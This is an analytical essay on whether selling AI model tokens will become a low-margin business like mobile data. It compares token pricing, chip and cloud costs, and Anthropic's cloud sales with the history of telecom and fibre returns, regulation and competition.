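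Offering two speeds reduces profit when nobody will wait more than ten seconds. If buyers value each task ten times as much, the fast service suits almost everyone, so offering two speeds reduces profit for most waiting times and adds no more than 1.5% for the rest. The method therefore seems to help least with the valuable work that supports the highest prices today. It would help more if tokens became cheap and hardware made up more of the price.

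The model also assumes a single seller, unlimited capacity, and no connection between how impatient buyers are and how much they will pay. McDougall and Sankaralingam expect that competition would limit prices but sellers would still offer both speeds. If a rival offered Ana a fast answer for $4, the first seller would have to match it, and its profit on the pair would fall from $10 to $4. Sankaralingam also works for NVIDIA, which makes both chips, although the published method lets others check the results.

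OpenAI charges more for faster service, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the surcharge, if any, is margin.

### Producing tokens more cheaply

A seller with lower costs than its rivals can keep making a profit even if buyers see no difference between their models. Narayanan and Kapur assume that the leading companies have similar costs. Google may be an exception, because it designs its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and runs them in its own data centres.

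Rolfes thinks this gives Google the best cost structure of the major model companies, since it does not pay another chip company's profit margin. In July 2026, Google charged $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, less than half of Anthropic's $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8. These low prices are only weak evidence of low costs because, as Rolfes notes, Google could also be subsidizing tokens with its advertising profits.

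Google can profit from its chips without running Gemini on them, because companies such as Anthropic will pay to lease them. Suppose a chip costs Google $1.00 an hour to own and another company would pay $1.70 an hour to rent it. If Google uses the chip for Gemini and earns $1.50 an hour, its token business appears to make 50 cents an hour, but renting out the chip would have made 70 cents. Some of the profit from cheap chips therefore belongs to Google's chip business, and selling tokens may add nothing to it. Leasing chips to Anthropic also gives a rival part of Google's cost advantage, depending on the price Google and Broadcom charge.

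Anthropic has also started to design chips. Sacra cites a report by The Information that Anthropic's chip team had 15 people in November, so the work is unlikely to lower the company's costs soon.

Owning data centres raises gross margin more reliably than it raises the return to investors. If the fictional Larkspur rented its servers at the market rate of $4.5 billion a year, its gross margin would be 35% instead of 50%. By buying them, it avoids paying a rental company's profit of $1.5 billion a year, but its investors could earn the same amount by investing the $15 billion elsewhere at 10%. Larkspur gains from ownership only if it can build or run the servers more cheaply than a rental company, or keep them busier.

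Raising server utilisation from 50% to 75% cuts the hardware cost of each token by a third. Large sellers can raise utilisation by combining customers whose busy hours differ and using the remaining time for batch work or research. Smaller hosts have less traffic to combine, so this advantage is harder to copy than the speed gains from free software, which every host can use.

### Selling through cloud providers

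The marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Buying through them saves customers from approving a new supplier, and Anthropic reaches buyers it would otherwise need many more salespeople to find.

Cloud providers charge AI companies for selling their models. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, by 龙玥, summarises a Reuters report on the confidential version of Anthropic's filing. Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through Amazon and Google in 2025 and paid them about $351 million, or 16 cents per dollar of sales. If the same rate applied to all cloud sales in the first half of 2026, Anthropic paid about $1.25 billion, more than half of what it spent on serving customers.

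Cloud providers can also see Anthropic's prices and contract terms, and they collect payment from many of its customers. At the end of 2025, 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic was due through Amazon and Google. According to the filing, what the providers know could influence how much computing they supply and how hard they promote Claude. Google has a particular conflict of interest because it sells Gemini on the same platform as Claude.

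The size of the cut a cloud provider could take depends on how many customers would follow Anthropic if it left the provider's marketplace. Of each $100 sold through a cloud provider, Anthropic keeps about $69 after the provider's $16 cut and $15 of serving costs. Selling directly, it would keep $85, ignoring extra sales costs. Anthropic would therefore earn more by leaving only if at least 81% of the customers followed. If only half would follow, a provider acting alone could raise its cut to about $42 before Anthropic would earn more by leaving.

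Competition between the providers makes such a large cut unlikely. An Amazon customer could buy Claude from Google or Microsoft instead, and a provider that drove Claude away might lose other business too. Anthropic's bargaining power therefore depends on customers wanting Claude in particular. If customers saw models as interchangeable, a provider could promote its own or ask for a larger share, and Anthropic would have little to threaten it with.

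Amazon's investment in Anthropic gives it less reason to squeeze the company than an ordinary reseller would have, but this protection is weak. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's stake was worth about $74 billion on paper when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, or roughly a fifth of the company. On that basis, taking an extra dollar from Anthropic would reduce the value of Amazon's stake by about 20 cents, leaving Amazon about 80 cents ahead.

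The providers have more at stake in selling computing to Anthropic than in their share of Claude sales. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion or more. These companies need Anthropic to earn enough to pay them, so if they take too much of its revenue from Claude, they could lose far more in unpaid computing bills. But the commitments also limit Anthropic's options, because it can stop selling through a marketplace much more easily than it can stop paying for the servers.

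## How telecom companies came to earn low returns

The companies that laid long-distance fibre in the late 1990s did far worse than the mobile operators in Evans' comparison, for partly different reasons.

### Fibre ahead of demand

An optical fibre is a strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. Digging the trench accounts for much of the cost of a new route, so companies usually lay more strands than they need and leave the extra ones "dark", with no equipment attached.

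In the late 1990s, builders expected to need the spare strands soon. The head of a state industry association told the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that capital was easy to raise and that officials were quoting statistics that the internet was doubling every 90 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a former AT&T researcher quoted in Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*, thinks traffic may have grown that fast in 1995 and 1996 but only doubled about once a year afterwards. A company that expected traffic to double every three months would have planned for 16 times as much after one year and 4,096 times as much after three. At the slower rate Odlyzko estimates, traffic would have grown about eightfold in those three years.

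Companies around the world laid 100 million miles of fibre in two years at a cost of $35 billion, according to the June 2001 Deseret News article *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Only 5% of the fibre in the ground was then active. Narayanan and Kapur write that capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years. Traffic that doubled every year would have grown 128-fold in that time.

These figures exaggerate the glut, because they seem to count dark strands that were cheap to add and that nobody expected to use at once. The telecom company Qwest told its investors that lighting a fibre cost one to two times as much as laying it, so a dark strand would compete with Qwest only if somebody paid for the equipment to light it (Shread, 2001, *Telecom Shakeout, Part II*). Qwest had an obvious interest in denying that there was a glut. But if its figures were right, half to two thirds of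 the cost of a working fibre came after the digging, and Evans' description of fibre as mostly a fixed cost is too simple. *Is glut killing fiber-optic firms?*, in the Deseret News, quotes an analyst who thought there was too little lit capacity to meet demand.

Telecom companies had enough capacity to make prices plummet, because carrying more data on a lit fibre costs almost nothing until it is full. They owed $650 billion and defaulted on $14 billion of bonds in the first half of 2001, according to Internet News' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*. US spending on telecom equipment, which had grown 17% a year since 1995, fell 24% in 2001, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). Narayanan and Kapur put the fall in telecom companies' stock market value at about $2 trillion.

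Bankruptcies did not help the surviving companies much, because new owners could buy the failed companies' networks and keep running them. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion at 10% to build a network. It must earn $100 million a year above its running costs to pay the interest. If it fails and someone buys the network for $50 million, the new owner needs only $5 million a year for the same return, and can charge prices that would ruin a rival still paying for its own construction. Something like this happened when a bankruptcy court sold Winstar's networks for pennies on the dollar. NYU Stern's *Letter from the Dean* compares the episode with the American telegraph boom of the 1840s and 1850s, after which Western Union bought rival lines until it dominated the industry.

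### More data for the same bill

Mobile operators cannot add spare capacity so cheaply. Everyone near a mast shares its capacity, so when traffic exceeds it, the operator has to add equipment or masts, obtain more spectrum (the radio frequencies that governments license), or shift some traffic to Wi-Fi. *Telecommunications operators and yield on investment* (Mattsson and Mölleryd, 2025), a study for the Swedish telecom regulator, notes that new mobile sites cost considerably more than upgrades to a fixed network.

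An operator's cost depends on traffic in the busiest hour, which determines how much equipment it needs. A film downloaded at four in the morning costs the operator almost nothing, but the same download at eight in the evening may mean it has to build another mast sooner. A price per megabyte doesn't reflect this difference, and Evans points out that it also means little to customers, who do not think of a map or a video call in megabytes. Operators replaced it with bundles that had a monthly allowance.

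Operators then competed by enlarging their data allowances. If one operator offers 20 gigabytes for $30 a month and the others offer 10 for the same price, its price per gigabyte is half theirs, but the customer's bill is still $30. Whether the operator ends up worse off depends on how quickly its equipment improves. Suppose traffic grows 25% a year and the cost of carrying each gigabyte falls 20% a year. The operator's total cost then stays the same, since 1.25 × 0.80 = 1. If the cost per gigabyte falls only 15% a year, total cost rises about 6% a year, and after ten years the operator is spending about 80% more to serve customers who pay the same as before.

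Mobile networks carried almost 300 times as much data in 2021 as in 2011, according to the network equipment maker Ericsson (2021). *Mobile data traffic* (2025), from the Swiss regulator ComCom, shows annual growth slowing from nearly 100% in 2018 to between 20% and 25% in 2024. The table combines traffic from ComCom and Ericsson's *Mobile traffic update* with revenue from PwC's *Global Telecom Outlook 2026*. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes.

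| | Traffic, exabytes a month | Mobile revenue, $ billion a year | Revenue per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 | 30 | 642 (for 2020) | $1.78 |
| End of 2024 | 164 | 744 | $0.38 |
| Mid-2026 | 220 | 799 (forecast) | $0.30 |

Traffic rose sevenfold in seven years and revenue rose by about a quarter, so revenue per gigabyte fell 83%. The revenue is the largest line in PwC's series, which is almost certainly mobile services. These figures are approximate because the revenue includes calls and texts as well as data, and the traffic includes home broadband delivered over mobile networks, which uses a lot of data for each dollar paid. Traffic was still growing 22% a year in the third quarter of 2026, when it reached 229 exabytes a month, according to IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* (2026).

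The Swedish data cover a longer period but combine fixed and mobile networks. Mattsson and Mölleryd report that customers in Sweden paid about 50 billion kronor a year from 2008 to 2022, while revenue per gigabyte fell from 140 kronor to 5. Mobile revenue did grow, but by less than 3% a year, from about 21 to 30 billion kronor, as people gave up fixed telephones and mobile's share of the total rose from 42% to 60%.

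### High margins on a great deal of capital

Evans is wrong, by most measures of margin, to call the result low-margin infrastructure. The table uses American data for January 2026 from NYU Stern's *Margins by Sector (US)* (2026), *Margin/ ROIC by Sector (US)* (2026) and *Economic Value Added by Sector (US)* (2026), all compiled by the finance professor Aswath Damodaran. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, so it leaves out the cost of the network wearing out. The cost of capital is the average return that a company's lenders and shareholders require.

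| | Wireless operators | Other telecom services | All non-financial companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 63% | 59% | 34% |
| EBITDA margin | 35% | 35% | 17% |
| Operating margin, before tax | 21% | 20% | 13% |
| Operating margin, after tax and adjusted for leases | 19% | 20% | 12% |
| Sales per dollar of invested capital | $0.55 | $0.60 | $1.43 |
| Return on invested capital | 10.4% | 12.1% | 17.7% |
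| Cost of capital | 5.5% | 5.4% | 7.7% |

American wireless operators keep more of each dollar of sales than the average company at every stage. The world's operators look similar, with an EBITDA margin of 36.1% in the second quarter of 2025, according to Twimbit's *Global telcos performance benchmarks Summer 2025* (2025). What drags down their return is the capital they need. The return is the after-tax operating margin multiplied by sales per dollar of capital:

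19.0% × 0.55 = 10.4%

Wireless operators are better described as low-return than low-margin because they need so much capital. An operator has about $182 invested for every $100 of annual service sales, compared with $70 for the average company. If it needed only $70, the same margin would give it a return of 27%.

Operators also have to keep adding to this capital. Evans' round figures of $1 trillion in revenue and $200 billion in capital spending imply that they reinvest 20% of revenue. The research firm Dell'Oro expects capital spending across the industry to approach 14% of revenue by 2029, and wireless spending to approach 11%, seven percentage points below its peak during the 5G buildout, according to Signal Integrity Journal's *Worldwide Telecom Capex to Decline in 2026* (2026).

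Mattsson and Mölleryd studied 139 listed operators worldwide and found that the average return on invested capital, weighted by revenue, fell from about 9% in 2008 to less than 6% in 2022. Both components of that return fell. In simple averages for operators outside Sweden, sales dropped from 86% of invested capital to 66%, and the after-tax operating margin dropped from 16% to 13%. On those figures, a little over half of the decline came from operators needing more capital for the same revenue, and the rest came from lower margins.

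### The dispute over the cost of capital

Whether a return of 6% or 7% is poor depends on the cost of capital. BCG's *Boosting Value Creation in Telcos* (2025) compares the median operator's return of 6.7% in 2024 with a cost of capital of 7.1%, and concludes that the industry was eroding shareholder value. But estimates of the cost of capital vary. PwC's *WACC over the last 12 months* (2026) gives 5.3% for telecoms in February 2026, and a 6.7% return is satisfactory by that standard.

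The cost of capital also moves with interest rates. PwC used 9% in a study of 2004 to 2013, and BCG estimated 5.4% for 2020. Operators' returns fell after 2008, but for much of that time investors also required lower returns. The gap between returns and the cost of capital may therefore have changed far less than returns themselves, which fell from 9% to 6%.

In January 2026, when operators were asking for permission to merge, economists at the European Commission found that large EU operators had on average earned returns close to or slightly above their cost of capital, according to Mobile Europe's *New CEPR paper questions European telcos’ returns*. Connect Europe's *On the profitability of the EU’s telecom sector*, a reply from two industry associations, objects that the average hides small operators that lose money for their shareholders, and that the economists left out goodwill, the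 amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of its separate assets.

A telecom company's measured return can depend heavily on whether goodwill is counted. Suppose a network cost $10 billion to build and earns $1 billion a year, a return of 10%. If another company buys it for $20 billion, the buyer earns 5%, although the network is as profitable as ever. The 5% matters to the buyer's shareholders, but the 10% is the better guide to whether building networks is profitable. Deutsche Telekom's *Profitability and financial position of the Group* reports after-tax operating profit of €19.0 billion for 2025, which is 20% of the value of the company's equipment, property and leased assets. Including its €133.7 billion of intangible assets, such as goodwill and spectrum licences, lowers the return to 8%. The 20% figure is too generous, though, because it excludes spectrum licences, which an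 operator cannot do without.

Connect Europe's other objection is stronger. An industry can cover its cost of capital on average even if half its companies do not, and each large group in the Commission economists' sample combines many national businesses.

Shareholder returns have also been more mixed than Evans' remark that telecom stocks "have gone nowhere" implies. European telecom shares were still 22% below their level at the start of 2016, according to the industry report *State of Digital Communications 2026* (2026). But share prices leave out dividends, and telecom operators pay unusually large ones. With dividends included, the median operator returned about 4% a year from 2020 to 2024. BCG (2026) puts the median return for 2021 to 2025 at about 9% a year, above the 6.5% that shareholders required, and credits mergers, calmer competition and rising stock markets. Shifting the period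 by one year more than doubled the result, so neither number deserves much weight.

### Competition between networks

Four mobile operators in one country need four networks, each covering most of the same towns and roads. This duplication lowers their returns even if customers pay the same prices as they would with three operators. In the invented example below, customers spend a total of $12 billion a year. Each operator needs $4 billion of capital to cover the country, and together the operators need another $12 billion for capacity, divided by their share of customers. Tax is 20%.

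| Invented figures for each operator, $ billion | Three operators | Four operators | Four operators, prices 5% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| Costs that grow with the number of customers | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Fixed cost of running the network | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After-tax operating profit | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Invested capital | 8.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Return on invested capital | 12% | 8% | 6% |

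BCG finds that mobile operators in three-operator countries typically earn 1.5 times the return of those in four-operator countries. In the example, duplication alone produces that ratio, and a small price cut increases it. Operators have reason to make such cuts because serving a new customer on an existing network costs little. Morningstar warns that a single low-cost entrant can permanently lower the returns of every operator in a market.

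Britain had four operators until Vodafone and Three merged, and only two of them were earning more than their cost of capital, according to Connect Europe. The competition authority approved the merger partly so that three large operators would compete to invest. In India, mergers have left the top three operators with 90% of the market, and BCG expects the two largest to earn much higher returns over the next two years.

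Home fibre shows the same effect of scale. Running a cable down a street costs nearly the same whether half the households subscribe or almost all of them do. The consultancy Kearney found returns of 6% in European countries where about 45% of homes with access to fibre subscribed, and 11% where up to 84% did, as reported in Advanced Television's *Europe's fibre rollout failing to deliver returns* (2026). Take-up and returns are both a little over 1.8 times as high in the second group, as one would expect if almost all the cost is fixed.

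Comparisons between continents are less clear. Gros and Magliano (2024) count close to 100 mobile operators in the EU and three dominant ones in the US. These totals exaggerate the difference in competition, because a customer in Lisbon cannot choose a Swedish network and each European country has only three to five operators. Mattsson and Mölleryd found no clear difference between European and North American returns in recent years. Their method may hide one, because it assigns each company to the region where its shares are listed, so Deutsche Telekom's large American business counts as European.

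High returns for operators don't necessarily benefit anyone else. Mattsson and Mölleryd cite studies in which more concentrated markets had higher prices as well as more investment. Returns in Europe are low partly because customers get a good deal.

### Regulation and spectrum fees

According to Narayanan and Kapur, their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation is the main reason telecom companies kept so little of the value they created. Regulators can limit prices, make an operator rent its network to rivals, or block mergers. CEPA (2024), an economics consultancy, similarly says that European regulation and competition policy made telecom services cheaper in Europe than in the US.

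A cap on returns can discourage investment even when it equals the average return investors expect, because it removes the good outcomes and leaves the bad ones. Suppose a new network has an even chance of earning 14% or 4%, an average of 9%. If investors expect a regulator to cap the return at 9%, the average falls to 6.5%, and those who need 8% will not build it. ETNO (2022), the European operators' association, makes this argument about fibre. A regulator can avoid the problem by allowing a higher return on risky projects, but it then has to judge the risk correctly.

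Regulators also have to estimate the cost of capital, and Connect Europe (2026) complains that they use data up to a year old. BCG estimates that the cost of capital rose by about 0.4 percentage points a year on average between 2020 and 2024, so using year-old data would have set operators' allowed return too low by roughly that much. The same delay helps operators when interest rates fall.

Regulation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Returns fell in all the regions Mattsson and Mölleryd studied, including North America, although the rules differed widely. Most of the detailed complaints about regulation also come from associations that lobby for looser rules.

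Spectrum fees also take money from operators. Suppose a block of frequencies would save any operator $300 million a year in masts and equipment for 20 years. At a cost of capital of 8%, the saving is worth about $2.9 billion today. If several similar operators want the block, the bidding will approach that amount, and the government will collect nearly all the benefit. The winner will earn only an ordinary return on the extra $2.9 billion it has invested, or less if it overestimated demand. Breakingviews' *Peak data growth is a quiet win for telcos* argues that heavy spending on spectrum and equipment often earned poor returns in the past, so slower growth in traffic may be good for shareholders.

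### Upgrades that customers do not pay extra for

An operator that builds a faster network can win customers from its rivals until they build one too. Each then has about the same customers as before and a larger investment to pay for. BCG describes some of this spending as unavoidable even when it earns less than the cost of capital, because an operator that didn't spend the money would lose market share. In 2026, BCG reported that neither 5G nor home fibre had yet significantly increased revenue per customer.

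Judging by the Swedish figures, mobile upgrades were less of a burden than operators often imply. Companies there invested 35.7 billion kronor in mobile networks from 2001 to 2007, while building 3G, about 5.1 billion a year. From 2008 to 2022 they invested 3.2 billion a year, even though traffic grew rapidly, because 4G mostly required new equipment on existing masts. Mobile investment fell as a share of mobile revenue in almost every year until 5G.

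Fixed broadband cost operators much more than mobile data. Investment in it averaged 72% of its revenue from 2008 to 2022 and exceeded 100% in the peak years. Most large operators sell both services and report one return for the whole company, so some of the poor return that people attribute to mobile data may come from laying fibre to homes, at least in Europe.

### Profits made on top of the network

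Mobile data made smartphones, app stores and video services possible, and the companies behind them earned far more from them than the operators did. Evans considers this the most important part of the story. But those profits were not in themselves a loss to the operators, and few people would have paid for mobile data without apps. The success of the app companies explains why operators missed the largest gains, but not why their returns on the network fell.

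Operators tried to sell more than a connection. Orange and Deutsche Telekom launched their own voice assistant in 2019. Orange soon stopped selling it and in 2022 built Amazon's Alexa into its television boxes instead. Operators' closeness to their customers gave them little advantage, because any software company could deliver a voice assistant over any network. Vodafone did better with M-PESA, a service for sending money by phone.

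In 2022, European operators asked the companies that generate the most traffic to pay a "fair share" of network costs. Mattsson and Mölleryd found the case weak for fixed networks, where better routers could handle the growth in traffic at a manageable cost. BT's network in Britain carried 25 terabits a second in its busiest hour in 2022, up from 18 in 2020. That was only 1.2 megabits a second for each of its 21.2 million lines, and BT's cost per unit of traffic was falling. The case is stronger for mobile networks, where extra traffic in the busiest hour can require new masts.

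## Where the telecom comparison holds and where it fails

Evans does not argue that tokens will go the way of mobile data simply because the two look alike. His case rests mostly on how model companies compete with one another, and he uses mobile networks as an example of an industry that grew enormously without rewarding its shareholders. Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. Serving more tokens requires more chips, much as carrying more mobile data requires more network equipment.
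2. A token, like a megabyte, measures the seller's cost. Customers cannot easily connect it with what they gain, so sellers need to offer some kind of bundle.
3. Around half a dozen companies make leading models. They use mostly the same science and the same data, and get mostly the same results.
4. Nobody has found a network effect, which would make a model more useful the more people used it and let one company pull away from the rest.
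5. Prices are high for now because computing capacity is short, but companies are spending a trillion dollars or more on new data centres.
6. Once the shortage eases, selling tokens will therefore drift towards a low-margin business, and the companies that build products on top will earn most of the profit.

Evans holds this view tentatively. He does not know how many uses will need the best models, whether those models will keep improving, whether the number of rivals will shrink, or whether a model will be able to do a whole job without other software. He compares detailed forecasts of token prices to a five-year broadband market forecast made in 1998, which might have been right about the first year but not about the shape of the industry.

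He also warns that analogies have no predictive value. Fifteen years ago, he recalls, many clever people expected Android to beat the iPhone because Android was open and the open Windows PC had beaten the closed Mac. So mobile data shows only that an important, expensive and fast-growing industry can earn little, and cloud computing, also on Evans' list, shows that such an industry can earn a lot. His prediction therefore depends on whether leading models are interchangeable and whether the shortage will end. Evans adds that every route to a different outcome needs something to change, which is true, but his own outcome also needs a change, because the shortage has to end.

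### How mobile operators and token sellers differ

The last column of the table compares token sellers with mobile operators.

| | Mobile operators | Token sellers | Effect on token sellers' profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of added capacity | Low while the network has room | Roughly in proportion to use, until chips or software improve | Higher, because they have reason to keep charging for extra use |
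| Life of the equipment | Long for masts and cables | Perhaps five to seven years for servers | Lower in normal times, but a glut ends sooner |
| Similarity of products | A megabyte is the same on any network | Models differ in reliability, especially on long tasks | Higher for difficult work only |
| Ease of switching | Moderate, and bundles hold customers | Very easy through an API, harder for finished products | Lower |
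| Number and location of rivals | A few in each country, with licensed spectrum | A few leading companies and dozens of hosts, selling across borders | Lower |
| Regulation | Rules on prices, network access and mergers, plus spectrum fees | Few rules on prices so far | Higher |
| Pace of improvement | A new generation about every ten years, available to every operator | New models every few months, from each company's own research | Higher for the leader, before the cost of research |
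| Finished products | Operators mostly failed to sell them | ChatGPT and Claude Code already sell well | Higher |

Both industries must buy equipment to grow, but mobile operators need much less. In the first half of 2026, China Mobile's customers used 16% more data on their phones, while the cost of running its network rose by 0.5% and its depreciation did not change, according to China Mobile's *2026 Interim Results* (2026). The company had probably built spare capacity with 5G, so growth will not stay this cheap. A token seller whose servers are already busy needs more chips or better software to serve 16% more tokens.

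The high cost of serving more usage may protect token sellers. Mobile operators could afford to give customers more data for the same bill, and competition made them do it. China Mobile's revenue from mobile data fell 10.8% in the same six months, according to *流量业务量增利减 三大运营商调整架构发力Token经济* in the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times. Its revenue per gigabyte fell about 23%. A rise in value-added tax from 6% to 9% explains less than three percentage points of the 10.8% drop. Anthropic bills most usage by the token, so its revenue rises when customers use more, unless prices fall just as fast. This advantage would disappear if business customers came to insist on fixed bills, as phone users did.

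Short-lived equipment costs more per year but makes a glut less dangerous. To earn 10% a year, $100 of equipment that lasts 20 years has to bring in about $12 a year after running costs, while $100 of servers that last five years has to bring in $26. Suppose demand stops growing when an industry has 25% too much capacity, and everyone stops buying equipment. The excess is gone after one year if a fifth of the equipment wears out each year, but takes four years to clear if only a twentieth does. Token sellers should therefore recover from overbuilding faster than fibre companies did, as long as they can stop buying. Anthropic's long contracts limit its ability to stop.

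Models differ from one another more than mobile networks do. Operators vary in coverage and speed, but a film looks the same on any network. In July 2026, Rolfes listed output prices from $4.25 per million tokens for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. No mobile operator could charge about twelve times as much as a rival for a gigabyte. Evans claims that the leading models get mostly the same results, but this fits easy work better than long tasks, where small differences in reliability multiply. Narayanan and Kapur think public tests show buyers how close the models are. They contrast model companies with Apple, which keeps its margins high partly by refusing to compete on features that buyers can measure.

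Token sellers are at a disadvantage because their customers can switch more easily than phone users. A developer using a router can change models in a minute, while a phone user has to change contracts. Telecom operators also retain customers by selling several services together. AT&T finds that customers with bundled services leave less often than those who buy only one, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AT&T's convergence strategy is working as per its 3Q 2025 earnings report* (2025).

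LLM API sellers also lack the local protection that mobile operators have, because a data centre in Texas can serve a customer in Portugal, and a Chinese company's open-weight model can run in either place. A mobile operator competes only with the few companies that have masts in the same country, and a newcomer needs spectrum that the government may already have licensed to someone else. Established operators can also buy spectrum from weaker rivals, as AT&T agreed to do with EchoStar in 2025. Narayanan and Kapur write that American railway capital brought estimated direct and indirect returns of 15% a year until 1860, before capacity caught up with demand and many companies went bankrupt. Railways had local monopolies too, which softened that fall.

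Governments regulate token sellers more lightly than telecom operators. They don't cap token sellers' prices, make them rent their servers to rivals or charge them billions for a licence. Evans thinks political intervention could rescue token sellers' margins. He notes that China was reportedly considering rules on open-source models, that some people close to President Trump had raised the same idea, and that export controls could expand. Buyers with fewer open-weight models to choose from would have less reason to leave closed ones. Rules that made it easier to move data between AI products would have the opposite effect.

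Telecom operators buy 5G equipment from the same few manufacturers, so none of them can stay ahead for long by upgrading. Fast progress lets a model company charge a premium for abilities its rivals don't have, but it also makes those abilities lose value very quickly. The venture capital firm Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026) reports that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 has fallen about 300-fold since March 2023. At that rate, it had halved roughly every five months by August 2026.

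Model companies have a better chance of selling finished products than telecom operators did. An operator had no special advantage in making a voice assistant, but Anthropic can design its models and Claude Code together. Narayanan and Kapur cite the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects a two-tier market in which customers doing the most advanced work pay high prices for the leading companies' products and everyone else uses open models. Lambert also expects those companies to let their API businesses decay. Evans could then be right about tokens even if Anthropic became very profitable.

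The differences that probably matter most are that model providers compete across borders and that their models vary in capability. When models are interchangeable, competition across borders makes tokens harder to profit from than mobile data, so Evans' comparison is too optimistic. The comparison doesn't apply when some models are more capable, because no mobile operator has ever had a network that could do work the others could not.

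### What other industries suggest

Airlines, like token sellers, pay for capacity in advance and cannot store what they fail to sell. An extra passenger on a scheduled flight costs an airline very little, so it will fill empty seats at fares far below the average cost of a seat. Narayanan and Kapur put airlines' typical net margin at 2% to 4%, often too little to cover the cost of capital. Hosts of open-weight models are in a similar position because they run the same models on the same chips, just as airlines fly the same planes. Anthropic shares the airlines' risk of unsold capacity, but no other company can offer Claude without its agreement.

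Leading-edge chip making developed differently from telecoms. Under Rock's Law, the cost of an advanced chip factory doubles every four years. Evans describes how this cut the number of companies at the frontier from dozens to a handful and then to one, Taiwan's TSMC. If AI followed the same path, one or two model companies would survive and could charge what they liked.

The cost of competing in AI has been rising far faster than that. OpenAI's spending on compute has tripled every year, a rate that would multiply it by 81 in four years. Yet the field has not been shrinking as quickly as rising costs alone would suggest. Evans points out that Mark Zuckerberg's and Elon Musk's companies both returned to the leading group within about six months. Investors have been willing to fund new attempts, and methods spread quickly between companies. But spending cannot triple every year for long, and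 some competitors may drop out when they can no longer raise the money.

TSMC also shows that a company can earn a small share of the value it makes possible and still earn a high return on its capital. Evans treats its net income of $53 billion last year, less than half of Apple's alone, as limited value capture. He conflates that with being a poor business, but TSMC is an excellent one. If app companies make far more from AI than model companies do, model companies will not necessarily have done badly.

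Cloud computing is the most encouraging comparison for token sellers, because it involves similar servers, similar customers and some of the same companies. *Why token optimization is a gift to the hyperscalers*, by the investment firm Marcellus, puts the operating margin of Amazon's cloud business at roughly 35% to 38%, and Google's at over 33% in the first quarter of 2026. American wireless operators earn 21%.

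Whether token sellers can match cloud providers' margins depends on where those margins come from. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks cloud services are very alike and that providers earn good money because so few companies can afford to compete. Narayanan and Kapur attribute the margins to how hard it is for customers to leave a provider. If Amodei is right, three or four model companies could do equally well selling tokens, but if Narayanan and Kapur are right, those companies will have to sell something harder to leave. Narayanan and Kapur's explanation fits the evidence better, because moving a company's databases and software to another cloud is a large project, while moving API requests to another model often is not.

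Marcellus adds that a cloud provider earns its usual margin on any token processed on its servers, whether the model is expensive or nearly free. The cloud business could therefore stay profitable even if the token business did not.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has compared his company to electricity utilities and, within the same six months, to Windows. Microsoft made high margins on Windows with little capital, while utilities sell a uniform product at regulated prices. According to Podcast Digest's *The most rational take on AI you'll hear this year* (2026), Evans responded to Altman's plan to sell AI on a meter, like water or electricity, by bringing up the margins utilities earn.

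A utility has captive customers, because nobody builds a second set of wires to the same house, and regulators usually let it charge enough to cover its costs and earn a reasonable return. If tokens were as uniform as electricity, their sellers would face a utility's low prices without either protection. A few sellers with unusually cheap computing could still profit, as power stations with low running costs do in many wholesale electricity markets. The most expensive station needed at each moment sets the price for all of them, so the stations that cost less to run earn a margin.

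### Telecom operators that sell tokens

In May 2026, China's three big state-owned operators began selling tokens much as they sell mobile data. The prices in the table, converted at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, come from TechNode's *China Telecom launches trial AI token subscription plans* (2026) and *China's three telecom giants race into the AI token economy* (2026), and Sixth Tone's *China's Top Phone Companies Launch Packages Covering AI Use* (2026).

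| Monthly plan | Price | Tokens | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, individuals, smallest | 9.9 yuan | 10 million | 0.99 yuan ($0.14) |
| China Telecom, individuals, largest | 49.9 yuan | 80 million | 0.62 yuan ($0.09) |
| China Telecom, developers and small businesses, smallest | 39.9 yuan | 15 million | 2.66 yuan ($0.37) |
| China Mobile, Beijing | 24.99 yuan | 10 million | 2.50 yuan ($0.35) |
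| China Unicom, Shanghai | 15 yuan | 6 million | 2.50 yuan ($0.35) |

On its smallest plans, China Telecom charges small businesses 2.7 times as much per token as individuals. China Daily's *Chinese telecom carriers turn AI tokens into mobile-style plans* reports that the company designed the business plans for fast responses, so some of the difference may reflect better service. The cheapest plans, at 14 cents per million tokens, are not obviously cheaper than buying from a model company. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost the same, although that price was for input only.

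In their announcements, the operators present tokens as a major change of direction. China Telecom claims in its *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) to have been the first in the industry to launch nationwide token packages, and reports that its TokenHub platform offers 142 models. China Unicom (2026) describes a "Token Supermarket" and a platform with more than 200 models. China Mobile has set up a Token Office and is building what it calls a token factory. Sixth Tone reported that China Mobile extended its plans to the whole country on May 20, but the company's August results mention only pilot projects in multiple regions.

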